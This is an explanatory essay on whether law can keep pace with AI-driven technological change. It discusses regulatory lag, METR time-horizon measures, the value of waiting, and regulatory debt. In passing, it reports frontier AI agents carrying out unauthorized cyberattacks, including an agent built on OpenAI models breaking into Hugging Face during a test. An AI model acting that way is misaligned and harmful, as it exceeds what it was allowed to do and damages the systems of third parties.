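# Whether regulation can keep pace with science and technology accelerated by AI

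## What would it mean for regulation to keep pace?

Governments regulate new technologies after some delay, while the technologies keep changing. Artificial intelligence has made this old problem worse because AI models have improved quickly, now do part of the research that produces better models, and are beginning to speed up work in other sciences. Whether regulation can keep pace depends on how fast AI is advancing and how long rules take to make. It also depends on what "keeping pace" means, which people who debate the question seldom define.

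In early December 2026, for example, the United States Congress was weighing several bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two years earlier, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), people knew AI mostly as a help with simple jobs such as looking up information or making images. In those two years, the length of a single Congress, frontier models had begun to solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. One of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, is "built to adapt as the technology changes", according to its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), rated it the strongest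 of three serious proposals but thought its biggest problem was time, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Instruments of regulation and two old problems

Regulation includes several instruments that work at different speeds. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies use the powers statutes give them to write more detailed rules that bind firms. A licence is permission that a firm must have before it acts. A technical standard is an agreed specification, which firms often follow voluntarily until a law or contract makes it compulsory. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes a firm pay for it. Hard law is binding and enforceable, while soft law consists of standards, codes, guidelines and pledges that no court enforces directly. An example of soft law is the AI accord that President Trump and six company heads signed in September 2026,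 which AP described as voluntary.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, list several reasons for governments to use these instruments: failures of coordination, costs that fall on outsiders, unequal information between buyers and sellers, and risks to a whole system. They also warn that in a fast-moving field a prescriptive rule can lock early assumptions into law.

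The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. Carvão and colleagues trace it to work by the legal scholars Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) and Gary Marchant and colleagues (2011). The claim could be true of one technology and false of another.

Regulating earlier would shorten the delay, but it raises a second problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are known, because firms and users have built so much around it. If Congress had legislated in 2024 for the AI of that year, it might well have written careful rules on chatbots and synthetic images, and none on software agents that break into other companies' computers. There is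 no general reason to expect the benefit of acting sooner to outweigh the drawback of knowing less.

### The stages of regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time from when a technology creates a need for a rule to when a rule that meets that need is enforced. During that time, somebody has to notice the problem, a legislature or agency has to decide what to do, the decision has to come into effect, and officials have to start enforcing it. Some of these stages can take much longer than others.

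The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates how a bill can be proposed quickly and then wait months for a decision. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the House introduced a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Four months later, on 26 November, the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

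If the bill passed, the department's rules would be due 90 days after enactment, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. That is fast for AI regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but after a 2026 amendment, its main obligations for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

Enforcement gets the least attention of any stage, and for AI it may be taking longer. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $2 million a day does not deter firms if officials cannot tell when they have broken the rule. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If so, the technology itself is partly responsible for how long the lag lasts, and regulation could fall behind at enforcement even if the legislature did everything on time.

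The stages describe a case where no rule exists. Often there is a law already and it fits badly. Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), distinguished four ways in which this happens:

- **A gap.** The new technology calls for a special rule, to forbid, restrict or encourage it, and there is none.
- **Uncertainty.** A law exists, but nobody is sure how it applies to the new conduct. Who answers for an intrusion that an AI agent committed without instructions is a question of this kind, and the SAFE AI Act would settle it by making developers liable.
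- **Bad scope.** The law covers too much or too little. A threshold based on training cost alone would catch an expensive weather model that threatens no one.
- **Obsolescence.** The reason for a rule has gone, or enforcing it no longer makes sense. A duty on an engineer to read every line of a company's code would go this way once AI wrote code faster than anyone could read it.

A law's scope can be wrong from the start. The Kill Switch Act, a bill prompted by the Hugging Face breach, might not have applied to that breach. The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

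The problems Moses distinguishes take different amounts of time to fix. Filling a gap usually requires all the stages. A court ruling or a page of agency guidance can clear up an uncertainty, and an amendment can correct the scope of a rule that already has enforcement staff.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, tried to make the delay measurable. Embodied AI means machines that combine AI with a physical body, such as warehouse robots and humanoids. Liu's worry is less about robots replacing workers than about governments finding out too late to respond. He splits the delay into three lags and gives each a question and some indicators:

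| Lag | Question | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | How long until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible? | Reporting frequency, reporting latency, share of deployments under standardized disclosure |
| Institutional | How long from a verified signal to a substantive response? | Delay before a regulatory review, retraining or competition intervention |
| Distributive | How long until support reaches the workers or regions affected? | Delay between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the delivery of support |

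Observational lag corresponds to noticing. A warehouse whose robots take over internal transport may keep all its packers and pickers, so the work changes but employment statistics don't. Institutional lag covers most of deciding and putting into effect. Distributive lag adds a delay that the four stages leave out, since a rule can be in force before anyone it should help has received anything.

Speed should be judged together with coverage, as Liu argues, because an agency can respond promptly to every deployment it sees but see only a small share of them. Liu also counts a response as ending the lag only if it is substantive, meaning that it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, and by that standard neither does an unpassed bill. Counting the opening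 of a formal review seems too generous, though, since a review can run for years and change nothing.

The scheme is so far a proposal without measurements. Liu concedes that data on general-purpose robots in use are thin. His example would trigger a review of a warehouse operator if robot hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while worker hours in the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent, but he presents it as an illustration with no empirical backing. The scheme's value lies in its questions, which apply to frontier AI with little change.

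### Measuring how fast AI is moving

The other half of the comparison is the speed of the technology. Two measures dominate the discussion.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Its staff time people on a large set of tasks, run the models on the same tasks, and fit a curve for each model. In the simplest version the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

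P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours therefore fails half the time on four-hour tasks, and the length it can handle reliably is a good deal shorter.

When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later progress has been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, put the doubling time at four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The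 models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its employees considered none of the results useful.

The main limit of the time horizon is that it is based largely on tasks whose success a computer can check, which are also the tasks developers can train models on most effectively.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also raises a statistical objection. It recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. Outside that range the linear assumption held up fairly well, so the correction probably affects the early part of the trend more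 than the recent part, where the horizons are hours long.

The horizons may be shorter for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates for the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, the task length at which they succeeded half the time was still only a few hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that at an 80 percent success rate the real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

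He seems right about the level, but the growth is harder to judge. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is weak evidence for any particular doubling time, because the figures are OpenAI's own estimates and the mix of tasks may have changed. It is still evidence that the growth is not limited to benchmarks.

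The second measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the level predicted from the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A single overall score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care more about the software score. The scores also carry statistical error, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) changed the method to state that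 uncertainty better. The points have no natural unit, so a model at 174 is not 5 percent more capable than one at 166, and calculations about doublings have to use the time horizon instead.

### Counting doublings

Suppose a rule takes L months to go from the first sign of a problem to enforcement, and the time horizon doubles every D months. Then the horizon doubles L/D times before the rule is enforced, growing by a factor of 2^(L/D).

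| Delay | D = 7 months | D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (roughly the Kill Switch Act's deadline for rules) | 0.4 doublings, 1.3-fold | 0.75 doublings, 1.7-fold |
| 18 months (the wait for most of the SAFE AI Act) | 2.6 doublings, 6-fold | 4.5 doublings, 23-fold |
| 36 months | 5.1 doublings, 35-fold | 9 doublings, 512-fold |

The first two rows count only one stage of the lag, so they make the legislature look faster than it is. Thirty-six months is a reasonable guess for the whole lag, given that agencies have often needed years for a single major rule. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" of a proposal to bar state rules for that long (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks half the time when the problem first appears. After 36 months, its successors handle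 35-hour tasks (less than a working week) if D is seven, and 512-hour tasks (about three months of full-time work) if D is four.

The result is very sensitive to D, which may change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If a doubling of pace carried over to the time horizon, D would fall from seven months to three and a half, and growth over 36 months would rise from 35-fold to about 1,250-fold.

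These numbers are weaker evidence against regulation than they seem. L/D measures how far the technology has moved since work on a rule began, but whether the rule is out of date by then depends on what it covers. A requirement to report serious incidents within 15 days applies as well to a model that can work for three months as to one that can work for an hour, and so does liability for break-ins. Rules tied to a technical feature go out of date much faster. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If training gets cheaper, equally capable systems will fall below that threshold, which could be useless after nine doublings.

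Harm does not rise in proportion to the time horizon either. A model that can do tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous, and there is no agreed formula for how dangerous it is. The danger depends largely on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential targets can defend themselves. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. The damage such a model could do depends heavily on how quickly patches reach users, so faster updates would reduce it even if the model stayed the same. A modest gain in capability may also greatly increase harm if it gets a model past an obstacle that had held attackers back.

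### A test for keeping pace

It makes more sense to compare the lag, L, with the time available to prevent lasting damage, T. This period starts when the technology creates the need for a rule and ends when serious harm becomes irreversible. Regulation keeps pace if L is shorter than T. The doubling time, D, matters only to the extent that faster progress shortens T or lengthens L.

T varies widely from case to case. If robots push down wages in a region, a government that responds two years late can still compensate many of the people affected, although some will have lost homes or careers that money can't restore. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, T ends more or less on the day of release, because nobody can recall the copies. Regulation can therefore come too late even for a technology that has stopped improving, while there may be plenty of time to regulate one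 that is improving quickly.

Legislatures can shorten L, for instance by giving an official emergency powers in advance, so that only noticing and deciding remain when a problem arises. Some people would rather lengthen T. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation.

The test is hard to apply because nobody knows T in advance, and for some harms people will learn it only by passing it. This is the Collingridge dilemma again. Regulators have to act on an estimate. If they act too late, the harm may already be irreversible, and if they act too early, the rule may address the wrong danger. But T is still the right quantity to estimate, because regulation keeps pace if it takes effect before serious harm becomes irreversible, whether or not it matches the speed of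 the technology. By that standard, the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act is too long only if AI is likely to do serious harm in that time that the Act would have prevented and that no later rule could undo.

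## Why does regulation fall behind technology?

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave an early general account of regulatory lag in *Social Change* (1922). He separated material culture, such as tools and machines, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to their tools. Material culture usually changes first because inventions build on earlier inventions. Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay before adaptive culture catches up. His main example was industrial accidents. Dangerous machinery spread through American factories from about 1870, but most states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910. Until then, injured workers had to sue their employers, and they often lost because judges applied rules on fault that dated from a time of small workshops.

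Adam Thierer gave a more recent version of the idea in a 2018 essay for Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose writers oppose most regulation of technology. He argues that innovators combine chips, sensors, data and software, all of which keep getting cheaper. The same has happened in biology, where the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. Thierer adds that people quickly come to rely on new products, which makes it very hard for politicians to take them away.

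Ogburn's theory of cultural lag describes the delay but doesn't explain why compensation laws took forty years rather than five. Technology also doesn't always come before regulation, since many countries banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had achieved it. More specific explanations concern the people who have to notice a problem, agree on a rule and put it into force.

### What developers know and regulators don't

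To write a good rule, an official has to know what a system can do, how customers use it and what safeguards would cost. A developer learns most of this by building and selling the system. The official has to ask the developer, who has an interest in answering selectively. Even when a company cooperates, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, outsiders may not see the most informative evidence.

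The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026) that regulators would lack knowledge they need even if developers kept no secrets. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central body can collect the knowledge needed for detailed economic decisions, because it is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. On this view, a disclosure law would help only a little, because nobody, including the developer, yet knows how people will end up using the technology. Secrecy and this lack of knowledge are probably both obstacles to regulating AI. Disclosure would show a regulator how a model behaved in testing, but not how people will use it a year later.

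Legislators may also know less about AI than they easily could. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had rarely or never used AI. One was Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. By contrast, Don Beyer, one of the members behind the SAFE AI Act, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. These politicians were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about Congress as a whole. Pallone also has a point, because an hour with a chatbot would teach a legislator something about the product but nothing about the company's unreleased models, which are the more important gap in legislators' knowledge.

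### Procedure and veto points

Once officials know enough to act, they have to follow a procedure. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that American rulemaking had "ossified". To make a new rule, an agency has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them. For major rules, it also analyses costs and benefits and sends the result to the White House for review. Then it defends the rule in court, where a judge may strike it down because the agency dealt badly with one objection. Each requirement has a good reason, but together they make rules take so much work that agencies write fewer of them.

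The ossification thesis also implies that old rules will stay in force too long, because amending a rule requires much the same process as making one. For a technology that changes every few months, this may matter more than the delay in making the original rule. McGarity expected agencies to turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement instead of making rules. These are quicker, but Dickinson objects that they make officials less accountable.

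In *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, Kaal reports some consensus that rising legal and evidentiary burdens have slowed agencies down. He gives no figures, and empirical researchers have disputed how large the effect is. A lack of staff can look similar from the outside, but simpler rulemaking would not provide more inspectors. When the *New York Times* asked the US Food and Drug Administration about hundreds of "rogue" stem cell clinics, Peter Marks, an official there, answered that the agency could not go after all of them at once.

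Legislatures are slow for a different reason, because a bill must pass several stages and can be stopped at any of them. In the United States it must usually pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, win the votes of 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and get the president's signature. Suppose a bill has an 80 percent chance at each of these six stages. If the chances are independent, it becomes law about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 without reaching the House floor fit this pattern. Kaal adds that legislators who agree a statute is out of date often disagree about how to update it, so the same stages that block new laws also preserve obsolete ones. They also block bad laws, which is largely why they exist.

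### Lobbying, rival jurisdictions and crises

Lobbying works well in a system with many veto points. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action (1965) explains who does it. A rule that costs one company a billion dollars gives that company every reason to fight. If the same rule saves each of 300 million people a few dollars, hardly any of them will write a letter. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, give two recent examples. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Anthropic privately sent lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden state disclosure rules and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. (After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.)

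Lobbying better explains why rules suit incumbents than why they come late. The Anthropic example is a poor fit for the claim that lobbying causes delay, because a company that drafts a bill wants a law. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) points out that large technology firms often ask for federal rules because one statute is cheaper to obey than fifty and because uncertainty is costly. George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Dickinson mentions that the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi because it found the state's age-verification law too hard to comply with, while its far larger competitors could afford to stay.

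Competition between jurisdictions gives governments another reason to delay regulation. If a country restricts a technology first and firms leave, it alone bears the economic loss, while other countries share any safety benefit. Each government may then wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer that everybody acted. Thierer uses the term "innovation arbitrage" for entrepreneurs moving to places that treat them more favorably. His argument is plausible, but he supports it more with general observation than with data. A large country can also still regulate what firms sell there, even if their laboratories move abroad. Competition should therefore discourage limits on research much more than it discourages rules about products.

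Many observers say that legislatures act mainly after a crisis. A scandal or disaster provides evidence, attracts the public's attention and makes it embarrassing to block a bill. But a legislature that responds to one scandal at a time passes laws that are narrow as well as late. One example in Ramzanali and Lenhart's history of American privacy law is the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1988 after a reporter obtained the video rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The Act protects little besides video records.

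Legislators can sometimes act on a warning before a crisis, at least when the project belongs to the government and needs their money. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed merging federal records into one database. Witnesses warned Congress about privacy, and the proposal failed before anybody built the database. For private technology, a crisis matters more in prompting legislators to act. But if the first serious accident is irreversible, a legislature that waits for it will act too late.

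Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and their shares surely vary by country and technology. Reforms that address one cause won't remove the others. Even if AI companies had disclosed everything, the eleven bills would not have reached the House floor, and a Congress without veto points could still quickly pass a useless bill because it had misunderstood the problem.

### The value of waiting

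Delay can also be useful, because a government learns while it waits. Rinehart compares this to a real option in finance. The option to build a factory next year is valuable to a firm even if it never builds, because it can find out about demand before committing its money. A regulator that waits to use its authority has a similar option. Rinehart argues that anyone judging a rule today should count the loss of this flexibility among its drawbacks.

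Suppose a new technology has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and nobody regulates it, it does 20 units of damage a year for five years, 100 in total. A rule would stop the damage from the day it took effect, but would cost 40 units, nearly all at the start, as firms redesign their products. After one year, everybody will know whether the technology is harmful.

| Choice | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
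|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never regulate | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then regulate only if harmful | 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting is the best choice, 10 units better than regulating now. This difference is the option value, which exists because waiting avoids an unnecessary rule half the time.

The result is fragile. Suppose the damage comes early, so that the first year does 50 units of permanent harm instead of 20. Waiting then costs (50 + 40)/2 = 45 and the government should regulate now. The break-even point is 40 units of harm in the first year. Entrenchment has the same effect through the price of the rule. If firms and users have built so much around the technology by next year that the rule would cost 70 units instead of 40, waiting again costs 45. (This is the late half of the Collingridge dilemma.)

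The example also assumes that the government can regulate as soon as it has the evidence. If it takes one year to notice the harm and two more to regulate, a harmful technology does 60 units of damage before the rule takes effect, and waiting leads to an average loss of (60 + 40)/2 = 50, which is no better than never regulating. Waiting for information is less valuable when the regulator will act on it late. The causes of lag that McGarity and Kaal describe are therefore a reason to start earlier, but also to avoid rules that will be hard to change.

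A temporary rule can do better than either a permanent rule or waiting. Suppose it cost 10 units for the first year and another 30 only if the government made it permanent. If the odds of that were even, the expected cost of acting now would be 10 + 30/2 = 25. The case for waiting thus depends on an assumption that rules are harder to reverse than technologies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* makes this assumption openly, warning of "irreversible regulatory costs". Some rules do fit that description, but the release of model weights is harder to reverse than any statute.

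Rinehart has two replies to people who think the risks are too high to wait. The first is that the government already has consumer protection powers, product recalls and more than 500 federal documents relevant to AI, so it isn't helpless in the meantime. This is a good reply where those powers cover the harm. The second is that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. This seems backwards, because detecting a harm is useful when there is still time to respond, and an existential catastrophe would leave no time.

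### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In Rinehart's argument, the regulator waits while firms carry on. The same reasoning can lead to the opposite policy of delaying the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* to find out when that would make sense.

The model economy has many sectors. Each can use an old technology, with quality Q_O, or a new one, whose quality, Q_N, improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage proportional to Q_N, on the assumption that a more capable technology is more harmful in the wrong hands. A sector may also be unable to switch back to the old one. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

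Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but time provides evidence. Let μ be the current probability that one is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, the probability falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If both technologies produce one unit of output per unit of quality, the planner should adopt the new one in a sector as soon as

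Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from adopting today. On the right, η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, so μλη is the risk at each moment of a disaster that traps the sector. The bracket is the present value of the loss from being trapped. It is the output lost because the sector can no longer use the old technology, plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. δ is the sector's damages as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Sectors with small damages adopt first, and the others follow as μ falls.

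Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50 percent chance of being trapped, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent and the old technology grows at 2 percent. Putting their numbers into the formula gives the following path:

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Share of sectors adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share if it grows 3.8% |
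|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, the last two columns show that the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after an early lead. One reason is that its potential damage also grows faster. The other is that most of its benefits are in the distant future, so a delay of some years loses a small part of them, while a disaster would spoil them all. Private firms would not wait this long because they bear only part of the damage.

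The paper's result, which is sometimes read as support for slowing AI down, depends on several assumptions. The damages have to be large. If a sector's damages would be smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The growth rate also has to stay below the discount rate, here 4 percent, which rules out the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the initial 20 percent by doubling the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain all such parameters are.

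A limitation that matters more for frontier AI is that the model assumes the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, and can do harm only in sectors that use it. The planner therefore delays deployment but never has to consider slowing research. The model doesn't cover harms from unreleased systems, such as the Hugging Face breach, and the argument for waiting to learn more would need to be made separately for development.

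The most disputed assumption is that society learns about danger merely by letting time pass. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if people discover harms only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. If full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with 35 percent probability, damage of 3, the expected value of one period of use is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would keep the technology out. With learning, and ignoring discounting, full adoption in period one loses 0.05 on average but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner then withdraws it if it is harmful and gains 1 in period two if it is harmless, which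 has a probability of 65 percent. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.60, so rapid adoption is best even for a mildly pessimistic planner.

Gans's conclusion weakens if the planner can't withdraw the technology. Full adoption then has an expected value of −0.05 in each period, or −0.10 altogether. With these numbers, the planner does best to try the technology in a little under half of the economy, which is worth about +0.10. Cautious use to gain information is therefore still worthwhile when adoption can't be reversed, but full-speed adoption is not.

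People learn about AI both by waiting and by doing. Testers discovered before customers did that some models could carry out cyberattacks, but nobody could have learned in a laboratory how teenagers would come to rely on chatbots. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model, in which the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, so holding back now preserves the option to stop later if bad news arrives. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology may scale and revising the cap as evidence comes in. They also note that a slower pace gives others time to develop safeguards and write laws, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

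### Does the law lag at all?

Dickinson denies that law falls behind technology. Everyone discussed so far accepts that it does, though they disagree about whether this is bad. Dickinson argues that the general principles of the common law, which judges develop case by case, already cover most new technology. For example, a person who carelessly injures another must pay, whether the cause is a haystack or a robot. On his view, an apparent gap in the law is usually uncertainty about how an old principle applies to new facts, which courts can resolve without a new statute.

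Detailed elevator statutes aged badly, but the ordinary duty of reasonable care still applies to elevators. Courts applied that duty when passenger elevators spread in the late nineteenth century, and by 1905 a treatise on elevator law was in its second edition. Legislatures added detailed statutes anyway. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

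He then argues that defamation law can apply when a chatbot falsely states that a mayor went to prison for bribery, even though no human wrote the words. Defamation has never required a human author, only that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. In 1983, a Georgia court applied it to a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The same rule covers a company whose badly designed model makes false statements, or one that leaves them up after a complaint. Deceptive website designs similarly fall under the law of fraud and the Federal Trade Commission Act.

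Dickinson concedes that physical accidents are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist, nobody may be able to trace the error to a careless decision, which negligence law requires. He points out that, by an old rule, courts can presume negligence in the types of accident that rarely happen without it. One court let a case against Toyota over sudden acceleration proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software fault. Another old remedy is strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay without proof of fault.

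Dickinson's argument is a strong one against panic, and it correctly describes many harms. But the history of the common law is less reassuring than he suggests. In one of the elevator cases he cites, a Wisconsin court in 1895 dismissed a claim against the manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that requirement only in 1916, in a case about a car, and other states followed over several decades. Ogburn's injured factory workers also sued under the common law. Judges can adapt old principles, but they have to wait for the right case, and they may take as long as a legislature.

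Some of Dickinson's "existing law" began as the kind of legislation he distrusts. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 created an agency to police unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 Congress amended it to also ban deceptive practices, even without the proof of intent required for common-law fraud. The Act is a general statute that has lasted, which supports his preference for general rules but not his preference for doing less.

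### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart think that relying on old laws causes problems that grow over time. They borrow the idea of technical debt from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who used it in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting working software. A quick patch gets a product out on time, but every later feature has to fit around the patch, and eventually programmers spend all their time coping with old shortcuts. Similarly, regulatory debt builds up when a government stretches laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to the new technology.

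In Ramzanali and Lenhart's latest example, from June 2026, the Commerce Department had no law for dangerous AI models, so it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest ones. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The speed makes this a success if regulatory lag is defined narrowly, but a private negotiation leaves no public standard for the next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote legal scholars who describe such presidential regulation as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

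Privacy law shows the longer-term consequences of regulation falling behind. In 1973 a government committee recommended that people should be able to see and correct records about them, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress applied those principles to federal agencies in 1974 but left out private companies. It later passed separate laws for bank records, video rentals, health and education, and the Federal Trade Commission extended its power over unfair and deceptive practices to cover part of the rest. AI developers now train models on data from markets that Congress never properly regulated, and a law that covered only frontier models would leave those markets as they are.

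The analogy has limits. Cunningham thought some debt was worth taking on, since having a working product sooner may justify messy code. Similarly, an old statute that stops some fraud now may be better than an ideal one that never passes. Ramzanali and Lenhart also do not measure the interest on regulatory debt, so it is hard to say when reducing it is worth the effort. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, but it would presumably face the same procedural burdens and lobbying as existing agencies.

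The two sides are partly talking about different laws. Courts have always expected to apply the duty of care to new facts, whereas Congress wrote export controls for a particular purpose, and officials distort those controls by using them for another. Dickinson might well agree that the video rental law was a mistake, but he would blame Congress for writing a rule about one technology, while Ramzanali and Lenhart would blame it for not writing a general rule about personal data.

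The common-law argument works best when the victim and defendant can be identified and money can repair the loss, as with a false accusation, a fraud or most car accidents. A new AI statute is often unnecessary for these harms, and the lag is shorter than it looks. Regulatory debt better explains diffuse harms like surveillance, where each person loses a little, may never find out and wouldn't think it worth suing. It also better explains harms that span several markets, because a judge decides one dispute at a time and can't redesign an industry.

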